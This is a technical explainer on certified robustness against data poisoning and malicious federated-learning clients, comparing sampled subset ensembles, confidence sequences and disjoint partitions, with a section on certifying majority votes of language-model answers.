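Every unplanned check of an ordinary bound adds to the chance of error, even if an operator reasonably wants to stop after seeing 50 unanimous votes. With four checks on separate batches, each at an alpha of 5 percent, that chance could reach 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent.

Errors accumulate more slowly when each check adds votes to the same sample, because successive checks share most of their votes, but they still accumulate without limit. The ordinary bound stays a roughly constant number of standard deviations below the observed share. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical result on random sums, the observed share will eventually exceed the true share by more than any constant number of standard deviations. An operator who never stops checking will therefore eventually see a wrong bound, whatever alpha they chose.

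A *confidence sequence* gives a new bound after each vote, and with probability at least 1 − alpha, all of its bounds are correct. The operator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. Voráček builds such sequences in two ways.

The simpler construction divides alpha among the checks. If the check after vote t gets a share proportional to 1/t², the total stays finite, but late checks get very little. Voráček instead checks only when the number of votes doubles, at 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives the kth check alpha/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to alpha. Between checks, the last bound remains valid and uses at least half of the current votes.

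Doubling makes the number of checks grow only with the logarithm of t. The width of the interval is then of order

√((log(1/alpha) + log log t)/t),

compared with √(log(1/alpha)/t) for a single planned check. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can have a smaller order. The added term is tiny, as log log t rises only from 1.9 to 2.6 between a thousand and a million votes.

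The other construction sets up a betting game for each possible value p of the label probability p_y. A gambler starts with 1 and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were the true value. If p is the true value, no strategy can make money on average, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha. The procedure therefore discards every p for which the gambler's money has reached 1/alpha, and the remaining values form the current interval.

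The gambler divides the stake between "for y" and "not for y" according to the votes so far. After H votes for y out of t, the share placed on y is (H + ½)/(t + 1). Adding ½ to each count prevents the gambler from staking everything on one outcome early and going bankrupt when the other occurs. Because this strategy does not depend on p, the same record of bets can be used for every game, and a computer finds the ends of the interval by binary search.

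The next table compares the methods for the 1,000 phones when the first 512 votes are unanimous.

| Method | Certified size after 512 unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| One check, planned for 512 votes | 61 |
| Check after every vote, with shares of alpha proportional to 1/t² | 56 |
| Check at every doubling | 59 |
| Betting | 59 |

Voráček's betting interval usually needed fewer votes than his other interval in his experiments, although it is wider for large samples because its width contains log t instead of log log t.

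### Sampling in stages

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) had already used fewer votes by checking the result at a few planned sample sizes. The operator chooses a target, such as a certified distance of 0.25, and draws 100 noisy copies of the input. The procedure stops and certifies the input if the lower bound reaches the target, or abstains if an upper bound shows that the target is out of reach. If neither happens, it repeats the check with a fresh sample of 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000 if needed.

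With four stages, the Bonferroni correction allows each lower bound to fail with probability alpha/4. The last stage has 120,000 copies rather than the usual 100,000 to make up for this stricter error limit when votes are unanimous.

The abstract's figure of up to 55 times fewer samples comes from combining the stages with another shortcut. The classifier was an ensemble of ten networks, and when the first five agreed on a noisy copy, the procedure did not run the others. With the stages alone and a single network, the largest reported reduction was about 34-fold, for a target distance of 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The first 100 copies were enough to decide 85 percent of those inputs, and under 2 percent reached the last stage. At a distance of 0.75, the reduction was only five- to sixfold, because certifying a larger distance requires a higher label probability and therefore more votes.

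Voráček compared this staged procedure with his confidence sequences on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether an image could be certified at a given distance. A fixed sample would normally contain 100,000 copies.

| Method | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1.25 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Dividing alpha among checks | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
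| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

The betting sequence used 40 to 73 percent fewer copies than the staged procedure, but the size of the advantage depends on the model. When Voráček retrained the network and repeated the test, it used 17 to 47 percent fewer. He checked at every 10 percent increase in the sample rather than at every doubling, which avoids a long wait between checks.

The confidence sequence has an advantage partly because it keeps old votes, whereas each stage of Horváth and colleagues' procedure discards the previous sample. It also has no last stage, so it can keep sampling on difficult inputs. If the label probability is exactly at the threshold, sampling may continue forever, so the operator still needs to set a maximum number of samples.

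These savings leave the target certificate unchanged. The hundredfold saving in the title of Seferis and colleagues' paper is different, because the operator accepts a smaller certificate. Their formula for the average certified distance, as a share of what unlimited sampling would give, is approximately

1 − 1.64·z/√N

when most label probabilities are above 0.8. As before, z is the number of standard deviations that matches the permitted error. For an alpha of 0.001, the formula gives 84 percent with 1,000 noisy copies and 49 percent with 100.

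Their measurements are similar. Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduced the average distance by 13 to 19 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 18 to 30 percent on ImageNet. Going to 100 reduced it by 45 to 49 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 51 to 56 percent on ImageNet. The loss of about 20 percent that they emphasise therefore applies to a tenfold reduction in copies, while a hundredfold reduction cuts the average distance by about half.

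An operator can also use fewer votes to recertify a network after changing it, for example by compressing it to run on a phone. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, estimate how often the old and new versions disagree on noisy copies of an input, and subtract an upper bound on that share from the old lower bound on the label probability.

Shares close to zero take fewer votes to estimate than shares near one half. In one example, reaching the same precision takes 41,500 samples for a share of 5 percent and 216,900 for 50 percent. Average upper bounds on the disagreement were about 1 percent or less, and certification ran up to 4.1 times faster. The method suits ensembles that sample parts of the input. For an ensemble of sub-models, the operator can simply count the compressed models' votes, because compression requires no new training.

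### Drawing each subset at most once

The binomial calculation requires the server to count a subset every time it is drawn. A repeat adds no information because its result is already known, and repeats are common when there are few possible subsets. The server can discard them if it also changes the bound.

Let M be the number of possible subsets, of which K vote for y. If the server draws N different subsets at random, the number of votes for y has a *hypergeometric* distribution, like the number of red cards in a hand dealt from a deck. The lower bound on p_y is K/M, where K is the smallest value for which the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes is above alpha. This works only if each subset always produces the same vote, so training must be deterministic, for example by using fixed seeds.

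Drawing without repeats multiplies the interval's width by about √(1 − N/M), the finite-population correction. If the server trains 500 sub-models for the 30 people in the activity-recognition experiment, subsets of three give 4,060 possibilities and an interval about 6 percent narrower. Subsets of four give 27,405 possibilities, and the interval is only 1 percent narrower. For the 1,000 phones, the difference is far too small to measure.

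Even a 6 percent difference may not change the certificate. With subsets of three and 500 unanimous votes, the binomial bound allows at most 118 opposing votes among the 4,060 subsets, and the hypergeometric bound allows at most 110. Both give a certified size of 5, the largest that a full count could give.

The correction matters when the sample is a large share of all the subsets. With the 435 pairs of people and the error limit used earlier for this dataset, the hypergeometric bound certifies a prediction against eight malicious clients, as the full count does, after 280 different pairs if all of them vote for y. The binomial bound needs 452 unanimous draws, which is more than the total number of pairs. Stopping at 280 pairs avoids about a third of the training, but it gives the same certificate only for inputs with unanimous votes. Training the remaining 155 sub-models would remove the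 sampling error for every input.

### When every test input shares the sub-models

The randomised bound and the hypergeometric bound work as well with sub-models as with noisy copies, because they make better use of the votes the server already has. Early stopping, by contrast, lets the operator stop after 50 votes on one image and continue to 50,000 on another only if each image has its own sample. When all inputs share the sub-models, training has to continue until the hardest input of interest is settled.

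The table shows how many votes it takes to certify an image against 20 malicious phones at a permitted error of 10⁻⁷. The middle column gives the number of votes if the operator guessed the right N in advance. The last column gives the number for the betting sequence, which requires no guess.

| Share of votes for y | N chosen in advance | Votes before the betting sequence stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 43 | 50 |
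| 90 percent | about 110 | about 140 |
| 75 percent | about 1,300 | about 1,900 |
| 70 percent | about 22,000 | about 35,000 |

Certifying a unanimous image takes seven more votes if the operator can stop at any time than if the sample size is fixed in advance. Suppose that 80 percent of the images are unanimous, 15 percent have a vote share of 90 percent, and 5 percent have a share of 75 percent. If each image had its own sample, the average would be about 160 votes. If the images share sub-models, the ensemble has to train about 1,900 of them to certify every image, compared with 1,300 if the operator had fixed N at that number.

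The operator can recover much of the saving by not waiting for every image to be certified. They might stop training once 80 percent of the test images are correctly classified and certified against 20 phones. In the example above, this would happen after 50 sub-models if the ensemble classified all the unanimous images correctly. The stopping rule is valid because the confidence sequences for all the images hold simultaneously throughout training, provided that each sequence uses alpha divided by the total number of images, including those left uncertified.

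The server can still stop early when classifying an image, because it does not need to run the remaining sub-models once the image has its certificate. In federated learning, the server can also train sub-models in small groups and spare the phones further work if the early votes are strong enough. Stopping early saves no training work if an operator trains all the sub-models at once on parallel hardware.

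### Language models that answer by majority vote

The same stopping problem arises with large language models. In a method called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times with random variation. Each final answer counts as one vote, and the most frequent one wins. No members are malicious here, so the certificate concerns only which answer would win if sampling continued forever.

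Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's Martingale Majority Certificate (2025) applies the betting idea to this vote. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) describes it as spreading bets over many possible probabilities for the leading answer and stopping when the accumulated evidence reaches 1 divided by the permitted error. The certificate then certifies that the answer leads in the model's own distribution of answers, assuming the samples are independent.

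An open question can have any number of possible answers, including some that have not appeared yet. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, handle this without a list of answers. The operator names a target answer before sampling, and the procedure tests whether it is the single most frequent one. It divides the permitted error ε equally among three parts:

1. A bet between the target and the current runner-up. Each vote for the target multiplies the stake by 1 + λ and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 1 − λ, averaged over several values of λ. The result must reach 3/ε.
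2. A lower bound on the target's probability, valid at all times.
3. An upper bound u on the probability of any answer not yet seen. After t samples, u is the smallest value for which (1 − u)^t/u is at most ε/3.

The procedure stops when the bet has succeeded and the target's lower bound is above u. Suppose that ε is 5 percent and that after 100 samples the target has 40 votes, the runner-up has ten, and the rest are scattered. With λ at 0.6, the stake has grown by a factor of about 15,000, so even if only 1 percent of the money was on that λ, the total is well above the required 60. An unseen answer can have a probability of at most 6.6 percent, so the certificate follows as soon as the target's lower bound exceeds 6.6 percent, even though the target has less than half the votes.

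The expected number of samples depends on the target's probability and its lead, but not on the number of possible answers. Ota and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can improve on this number by more than logarithmic factors, as long as the target's probability is not very small.

The same kind of bet could certify a subset ensemble whose top label has less than half the votes, although their paper does not cover malicious members. The lead would have to exceed a threshold g = 2s(m) instead of zero. Each vote would multiply the stake by 1 + λ(1 − g) if it is for y, 1 − λ(1 + g) if it is for z, and 1 − λg if it is for any other label. The test is valid if the label is chosen beforehand and λ is below 1/(1 + g).

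### Correlated answers

All of these certificates assume independent votes. A language model's answers can be correlated when several continue the same partial line of reasoning, or when an operator pools answers to questions of different difficulty. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that this correlation changes what the certificate certifies.

Suppose the model first picks a line of reasoning at random and then produces 1,000 answers from it. The certificate correctly describes what the model answers when it reasons that way. It does not show what the model would answer on average over all the ways it might have begun. If the correlation between answers is ρ, then N answers contain as much information about that average as

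N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, when the operator estimates the average by the observed share. This number can never exceed 1/ρ.

In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation from pooling questions was 0.44 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.48 on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, so the effective sample size per question was only about two. This made little difference on GSM8K, because the model nearly always repeated its leading answer. On AIME, the leading answer had less than half the votes on average, yet the certificate crossed its threshold on 24 percent of the questions. Those crossings are legitimate evidence about the individual questions, but they would be wrong far more often than the nominal 5 percent if treated as claims about the model's average behaviour on AIME.

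For the average claim, the remedy is to treat each question as one observation. If the number of answers is fixed and adding questions creates no overhead, collecting one answer per question gives the most information. By the same calculation, running one sub-model on 100 noisy copies of an input would provide only about as much information as two independent votes at a correlation of 0.48.

### Agreement and correctness

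A certificate that an answer is the most frequent one is not evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. A majority vote over thousands of samples would almost always be wrong, even though a single sample is right 30 percent of the time. Ota and colleagues' procedure would correctly certify the wrong answer as the most frequent one.

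Li and Long (2026) show in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that if the correct answer leads every other answer by at least Δ, a vote over b samples is wrong with probability at most (c − 1)·exp(−bΔ²/2), where c is the number of possible answers. Extra votes therefore reduce the error exponentially when the correct answer is the most frequent, but they can make the result worse when it is not.

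Certifying correctness requires questions with known answers. Li and Long use a procedure's results on such questions to bound its error rate, where the procedure includes the prompt, number of samples and stopping rule. The bound remains valid even if the operator compares many procedures and stops collecting questions whenever they choose, as long as the list of procedures was fixed beforehand.

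With three candidate procedures, no observed errors and a permitted failure probability of 5 percent, the certified limit on the error rate is 52 percent after 16 questions, 7 percent after 256 and 2.1 percent after 1,024. On the full GSM8K test set, the certified limit was 10.9 percent, while the error rate on held-out questions was 3.9 percent. Ordinary error bars for the procedure that looked best were too optimistic in up to 22.5 percent of random splits of the data, rather than the intended 5 percent.

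## What a sampled certificate does and does not guarantee

Cao and colleagues' theorem applies to the ideal ensemble, but users receive a label from the 500 sampled sub-models that the server trained. Without an attack, the two labels almost always agree on any input that has a certificate. An attack can reduce the winning label's lead in the ideal ensemble to almost nothing without changing that label, and a different label may then get the most votes from the 500 sub-models.

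### A narrow lead under attack

Suppose every possible sub-model of the 1,000-phone ensemble votes for y on an image, so the ideal ensemble's certified size is 66. An attacker chooses phones without knowing which subsets the server drew, then uses them to change every vote they can affect from y to z.

| Malicious phones | Ideal ensemble's votes still for y | Chance that 500 sub-models return z |
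|---|---|---|
| 40 | 66.4 percent | negligible |
| 50 | 59.7 percent | about 5 in a million |
| 60 | 53.7 percent | 5 percent |
| 66 | 50.4 percent | 44 percent |

With 66 malicious phones, the certificate is still true, but the label users receive is close to a coin toss. A server with 500 sub-models can certify a prediction against at most 60 malicious phones, and even with 60, z wins 5 percent of the time.

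The risk is larger if the ideal ensemble was not unanimous before the attack. Five hundred unanimous votes show only that p_y is at least about 0.968. If p_y is 0.968, 60 malicious phones can cut it to 0.505, and a newly drawn set of 500 sub-models would return z about 40 percent of the time. The alpha of 0.001 limits only the chance that the certificate is wrong about the ideal ensemble, so it does not cover these errors.

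Cao and colleagues describe certified accuracy at m as a lower bound on accuracy under any attack by up to m clients. This is correct if the server has trained every possible sub-model. If it has trained only a sample of them, the bound applies to the ideal ensemble, and users may see accuracy below that bound when m is close to the certified size of many inputs.

One remedy is to test the lead each time the system makes a prediction. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes how randomised smoothing does this with a test by Hung and Fithian. The system compares the votes for the two leading labels and abstains unless a fair coin would be very unlikely to produce such an uneven split. The test also suits subset ensembles, because their votes are independent draws too.

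With 500 votes split between two labels and a permitted error of 0.1 percent, the system returns the winning label only if it has at least 288 votes. In the example with 60 malicious phones, the expected count for y is only about 269, so the system would abstain about 96 percent of the time and almost never return z. The server's certification procedure has its own abstention rule, so running it again on the new votes gives the same protection. That protection is lost if the server certifies once and then returns the plain majority label from later training runs.

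Abstaining prevents wrong labels, but it lets an attacker stop the system from answering. In this example, the test abstains more than half the time when 54 or more phones are malicious.

An operator who always needs an answer can require a margin when computing the certificate. Instead of asking only that y stay ahead after the attack, the server asks that it stay ahead by at least g:

lower bound on p_y − upper bound on p_z > 2s(m) + g,

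where s(m) is again the share of subsets that m malicious members reach. By Hoeffding's inequality, N sampled votes then fail to give y a majority with probability at most exp(−N·g²/2). For 500 votes and a probability of 0.1 percent, g is about 17 percentage points. A unanimous vote then certifies 47 phones instead of 60. Applying the same limit to all 10,000 test images together requires a margin of 25 points and lowers the certified size to 40.

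### Attackers who know the subsets

Both remedies still assume that the attacker chose the phones without knowing which subsets were drawn. A phone is in five of the 500 subsets on average, but by the binomial distribution, about 31 of the 1,000 phones are in ten or more, and the most frequently drawn phone is usually in 13 or 14.

An attacker who knows the subsets can take over the phones that appear in the most subsets. The estimates below assume a typical draw in which all 500 sub-models vote for y. They are not from Cao and colleagues.

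- Malicious phones chosen blindly reach half of the subsets, on average, when there are about 66 of them.
- Taking the phones with the most subsets, and ignoring overlaps, reaches more than half with about 33.
- Choosing each new phone for the number of subsets it adds takes about 28.

An attacker who knows the draw therefore needs only 28 phones, less than half of the 60 in the certificate. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes the ideal ensemble over all possible subsets and not the 500 sub-models in use. The 28 phones reach only about 25 percent of all possible subsets, so the ideal ensemble keeps its label by a wide margin even though the attacker has changed the prediction of the 500 sub-models.

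The server can keep the list of subsets secret and draw a new one for each training run. The list may be hard to keep secret in federated learning, because a phone's network traffic can reveal how many sub-models it helps to train. Predictable random numbers also undermine the guarantee, because an attacker who can reproduce the draw knows the subsets.

A larger sample also makes this knowledge less useful. With 10,000 sub-models, each phone would be in 100 subsets on average, and the most frequently sampled phone would be in about 130, or 1.3 times the average. With 500 sub-models, the ratio is nearly three. However, the larger sample takes 20 times as much training.

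### Certifying the subsets that were drawn

If the attacker may know the subsets, the operator needs a certificate for those particular subsets. This replaces the probability calculation with a coverage problem, in which the operator looks for the group of m members that does the most damage.

For a given test input and rival label z, each reached subset reduces y's lead over z by two votes if it originally voted for y, by one if it voted for a third label, and by zero if it already voted for z. The certified size is the largest m for which no group of m members can erase y's lead over any rival. This certificate has no failure probability alpha, because the votes are known exactly and the attacker may know everything about the draw.

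When the vote is unanimous, the question is how few members can reach half of the subsets. Chen and colleagues show that finding the smallest group that reaches more than half is itself NP-hard, but a safe answer is easy to compute. If no member belongs to more than Γ of the N subsets, reaching half takes at least N/(2Γ) members. (Their printed formula has the size of the training set in place of the number of subsets, which makes the bound far too large.)

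If the busiest phone is in 14 subsets, an attacker needs at least 18 phones. Adding up the counts of the busiest phones gives a better bound. In a typical draw, the top 22 phones together fill about 241 places in subsets, so they cannot reach 250 subsets even if no two of them share a subset. Since the attack with 28 phones succeeds, the exact certified size is between about 22 and 27.

For a whole test set, Chen and colleagues write the search as an integer program. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the attacker's budget. Subtracting the largest possible number of changed predictions from the size of the test set gives the number that are guaranteed not to change, but does not identify which ones.

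Their smallest example has three sub-models and three test images. Each image has a 2–1 vote, with a different sub-model in the minority each time. An attacker who controls one sub-model can overturn any one of the three predictions, so certifying the images separately certifies none of them. But the attacker cannot change the prediction for the image on which that sub-model was already in the minority, so at least one prediction survives any such attack.

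On two datasets with two labels each, the solver found the exact answer within about 100 seconds. It could not solve the ten-label image datasets exactly in the 20,000 seconds allowed. A solver that runs out of time can still give an upper limit on the damage, which yields a valid but weaker certificate.

Certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 predictions together raised the number of certified predictions from 2,737 to 3,621. This test used 50 sub-models and a poison budget, which is roughly the number of poisoned training images, equal to 5 percent of the number of sub-models. The next table is for Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing. Chen and colleagues trained 100 sub-models on 600 images each and also computed Jia and colleagues' sampled certificate from the same number of sub-models.

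| Poison budget | Sampled certificate for the ideal ensemble | Actual subsets, each prediction separately | Actual subsets, all predictions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,169 | 7,548 | 8,053 |
| 10 | 6,808 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 6,187 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 3,791 | 0 | 0 |

At a budget of 5, the certificates for the actual subsets are better because they have no sampling error, but at 10 they certify nothing. Images belong to one subset on average, but about 30 of the 60,000 belong to six or more, and ten well-chosen images can affect most of the sub-models. The sampled certificate does not reflect this because every image belongs to the same share of the ideal ensemble's subsets.

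The sampled certificate ranks below the other two only in the first row, although Chen and colleagues rank it last in their summary. The columns also describe different ensembles, so they don't support a direct ranking. An operator who expects the attacker to know the subsets should use the columns for the actual subsets, even though their values fall to zero much sooner. Assigning members to fixed, disjoint groups avoids the uneven counts that cause this fall.

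A certificate for particular subsets also requires reproducible sampling and training, as Chen and colleagues point out. Otherwise, two runs on the same clean data could give different labels, and there would be no single prediction to certify. The operator can ensure reproducibility by storing the subsets and random seeds, and the certificate holds even if the attacker obtains them.

### When the data may already be poisoned

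The theorems start from clean data and describe what an attack could change. In practice, an operator often has a dataset that someone may already have poisoned, and no clean copy to compare it with.

The certificate still applies because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. For a clean dataset D and a poisoned dataset D′, Jia and colleagues define the number of poisoned examples as

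max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|,

where |D| is the number of examples in D and D ∩ D′ contains the examples that the two datasets share. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and modifications that turns one into the other. Swapping D and D′ does not change it. If an attacker changed 100 examples, the clean dataset is also 100 changes away from the poisoned one.

The theorem does not require the starting dataset to be clean, so the operator can compute the certificate from the observed data. If the certified size is 300 and the attacker poisoned at most 300 examples, the certificate covers the clean dataset, so the ideal ensemble would have predicted the same label from it. The same argument works for phones, because the number of clients that differ between two groups of equal size is also symmetric.

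Used this way, the certificate avoids the earlier problem with narrow leads. The server counts votes from the possibly poisoned data and issues a certificate only if those votes establish the winning label. When it does, the user receives the label that the ideal ensemble would have predicted from clean data, except with the permitted probability of error.

Knowing the subsets helps an attacker less if the operator draws them after collecting the data, because the attacker cannot use the draw to choose which examples to poison. In federated learning, this protection holds only if the operator draws the subsets after the attacker has chosen which phones to control, and the attacker cannot take over more phones during training.

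The conclusion depends on a limit on the size of the attack, which the operator cannot learn from the certificate. Suppose an attacker controls 200 of the 1,000 phones. At least one of these phones appears in 89 percent of the subsets, so the attacker can make about 447 of the 500 sub-models vote for the wrong label z. The server then returns z with a certified size of 35. This certificate is true, since changing any 35 phones would not alter the ideal ensemble's label, but it does not cover restoring the clean data, which would mean changing 200.

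### Stability, correctness and security

A certificate guarantees that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If poor training makes all 500 sub-models label every image a 7, every image gets a certified size of 60, even though only about a tenth of the labels are right. Certified accuracy excludes such errors on a test set, where the correct labels are known, but not on new inputs after deployment.

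Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the language of "guarantees" and "certified defences" hides this distinction. They write mainly about attacks that alter the input at prediction time. In that setting, the certified distance is the distance to the nearest input with a different label, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the input and changed its label, the certificate protects the attacker's label. The certificate alone cannot show whether this has happened.

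Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays the same if the attacker's changes are within the certified distance. The operator needs a separate reason to believe that the attacker will stay within it. When the clients are phones, this depends on how hard it is to add malicious ones. A certified size of 60 gives little protection if one computer can register hundreds of simulated phones, as Cao and colleagues warn, but it is more reassuring if every client is a hospital with a signed contract.

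Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where a successful attack might or might not exist, and they recommend giving access only to trusted users. In a subset ensemble, a public list of certified sizes would show which predictions might change with only a few malicious phones. An operator who trusts the certificate too much may also neglect other protections, and Cullen and colleagues say that certificates may then provide more "security theater" than security.

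A defender of certificates might reply that a partial guarantee still improves security, or that certificates are currently a research tool for technical users and researchers are not responsible for other people's expectations. Cullen and colleagues, who raise both replies, agree that a partial improvement is real and that basic research matters. But they think the word "guarantee" is likely to mislead people who do not know its limits, including non-technical decision-makers.

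The defenders' first reply is convincing when an operator can justify a limit on the number of malicious members. Subset certificates are easier to interpret here than many certificates for altered images. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified distance of 2 means little to a user who does not know how far apart ordinary images are. An operator can compare a certified number of phones with the number an attacker could realistically register or take over.

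## Fixed disjoint groups as an alternative to sampling

A server can avoid estimating label probabilities by putting each phone in exactly one group. With 1,000 phones in 500 groups of two, it trains one sub-model per group and counts all 500 votes. The certificate then applies to the same ensemble that users query, and it holds with certainty.

A malicious phone belongs to one group, so it can change at most one vote and cut the lead by at most two. If y gets n_y votes and the runner-up z gets n_z, the certified size is

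m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − t)/2⌋,

where ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed list, and t is 1 if z comes before y in that list and 0 otherwise. A unanimous vote of 500 groups therefore has a certified size of 249, or 250 if y is the first label.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed this method for training examples, at about the same time as Jia and colleagues certified bagging. They assign each example to a group using a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns the example into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values and divide by the number of groups, and the remainder determines the group. Because an example's group depends only on its own content, inserting or deleting one example changes only one group. If the operator instead dealt the examples into groups in order, deleting the first one would move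 all the others to different groups.

Altering an example can move it to another group, which changes both the old group and the new one. An alteration therefore counts as a deletion plus an insertion. A certified size of 448 covers 448 insertions or deletions, but only 224 arbitrary alterations.

The guarantee also requires that a group with unchanged data always produces the same vote. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group before training, so that their arrival order has no effect, and fix the random seed. (Some parallel hardware adds numbers in a varying order, so a fixed seed may not be enough.) They give each group a different seed, which makes the sub-models' errors less alike and improves the vote. This causes no problem here because the server counts every vote. Ties need a fixed rule because a random choice could change the label without any attack.

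The table shows their results, including those for a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50 percent.

| Dataset | Groups | Examples per group | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93.4% | 509 |
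| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 36% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more groups raises the largest possible certified size, which is about half the number of groups, but leaves each sub-model with less training data. On MNIST, 20 images are enough to train a sub-model that votes usefully. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 groups to 250 raises the maximum from about 25 to 125, but the sub-models become so inaccurate that the typical certified size falls.

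If the attacker can change only labels, every sub-model can safely learn from all the images without their labels. Each one then needs only a few labelled examples of its own. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, this version was 89 percent accurate and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

The certificate applies to any input the operator classifies, so it also limits backdoor attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not make the ensemble misclassify when the training data are clean.

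### Grouping clients instead of examples

Cao and colleagues apply the same idea to federated learning in FLCert-D (deterministic), and their sampled version is FLCert-P (probabilistic). FLCert-D assigns each client to a group by hashing its user ID, which the client cannot change after registration. A malicious client stays in the same group however it changes its data, so it can affect only that group.

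Hashing makes the groups uneven. If a server hashes 1,000 client IDs into 500 groups, about 68 groups will be empty on average, and their sub-models will have no training data. When the server knows all the clients in advance, it can shuffle the list and split it into equal groups. The certificate still holds if malicious clients cannot influence the list or the shuffle.

### The comparison at equal training cost

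Suppose a server trains 500 sub-models, each on a pair of phones, and the pairs are either disjoint or drawn at random. Either way, each phone takes part in one sub-model on average, so the training work is the same. The next table gives the certified size at the permitted error used earlier, 10⁻⁷ per image, assuming that all votes not for y go to z and that z comes before y in the list of labels.

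| Share of votes for y | Disjoint pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 249 | 270 |
| 90 percent | 199 | about 170 |
| 75 percent | 124 | 72 |
| 60 percent | 49 | abstain |

Random pairs certify more phones only when the vote is nearly unanimous. (Halving alpha, to allow for choosing the label from the same votes, lowers 270 to 269.) With more dissent, sampling error reduces the number of certified phones by more than the random draw increases it.

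The gain comes from pairs that contain two malicious phones. With 250 malicious phones, there are 31,125 such pairs among the 499,500 possible ones, so the malicious phones appear in only 43.8 percent of all pairs, whichever phones they are. With disjoint pairs, an attacker who knows the grouping can choose 250 phones from 250 different pairs and influence exactly half of the votes.

The larger certificate doesn't mean that random pairs protect users better. If the attacker chooses phones without knowing the grouping, disjoint pairs also benefit from overlap, because some malicious phones land in the same pair. Suppose 270 phones chosen this way are malicious and every clean sub-model votes for y. By a calculation that is not from the papers, 500 disjoint pairs then fail to give y a majority in about 1 in 10,000 groupings. With 500 random pairs, the wrong label wins about 7 percent of the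 time, because the number of pairs with a malicious phone varies much more. An attacker who knows the random draw would typically need fewer than 100 phones to make the wrong label win.

Group size also affects the comparison. For a unanimous vote among 1,000 phones, 200 disjoint groups of five certify the prediction against 99 malicious phones, and the same number of random subsets certify it against 103. With 100 groups of ten, disjoint groups tolerate 49 malicious phones and random subsets tolerate 42. With 20 groups of 50, disjoint groups still tolerate nine, but random sampling certifies nothing because 20 votes are too few at this error limit.

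### What the experiments found

Cao and colleagues compared their two versions at equal expected cost, with alpha at 0.001 for each test set.

| Dataset | Clients | Groups | Average clients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Activity recognition | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| Reddit next-word prediction | 80,000 | 500 | 160 |

On MNIST and Reddit, the disjoint groups had higher certified accuracy when few clients were malicious, and the random subsets did better when many were. This matches the arithmetic above. To certify an image against 100 malicious clients on MNIST, disjoint pairs need at most about 70 percent of the votes, while random pairs need about 80 percent. Random pairs have the advantage at the largest attack sizes, where only images with nearly unanimous votes remain certified.

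The random subsets certified nothing on CIFAR-10 or the activity data. No vote could have produced a certificate, since one requires at least 24 unanimous votes for CIFAR-10 and 22 for the activity data. Cao and colleagues instead attribute the result to inaccurate estimates from too few groups.

With 100 of the 1,000 phones malicious, the disjoint groups had a certified accuracy of 81 percent on MNIST when the images were spread evenly over the phones, and about 74 percent when about half of each phone's images showed the same digit.

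Neither number is directly comparable with the earlier 88 percent at 20 malicious phones, because that ensemble used random subsets of ten phones and trained each sub-model for 3,000 rounds instead of 200. With subsets of that size, it could not have certified any image against 100 malicious phones.

Training disjoint groups doesn't have to require more work from each phone than training an ordinary shared model. When a shared model trains for 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the phones in each, every phone takes part in about 100 rounds. With the same 100 rounds per phone, the disjoint groups reached 73 percent certified accuracy on the uneven MNIST data, compared with 74 percent after longer training.

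*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares published CIFAR-10 results for disjoint groups and random subsets of training examples. Disjoint groups certified more than 46 percent of test images against ten poisoned examples and about 34 percent against 20, while random subsets certified less than 40 and 25 percent. The two figures for disjoint groups come from different ensembles, of 50 and 250 groups, but the 250-group ensemble alone was still ahead, at 44 and 34 percent.

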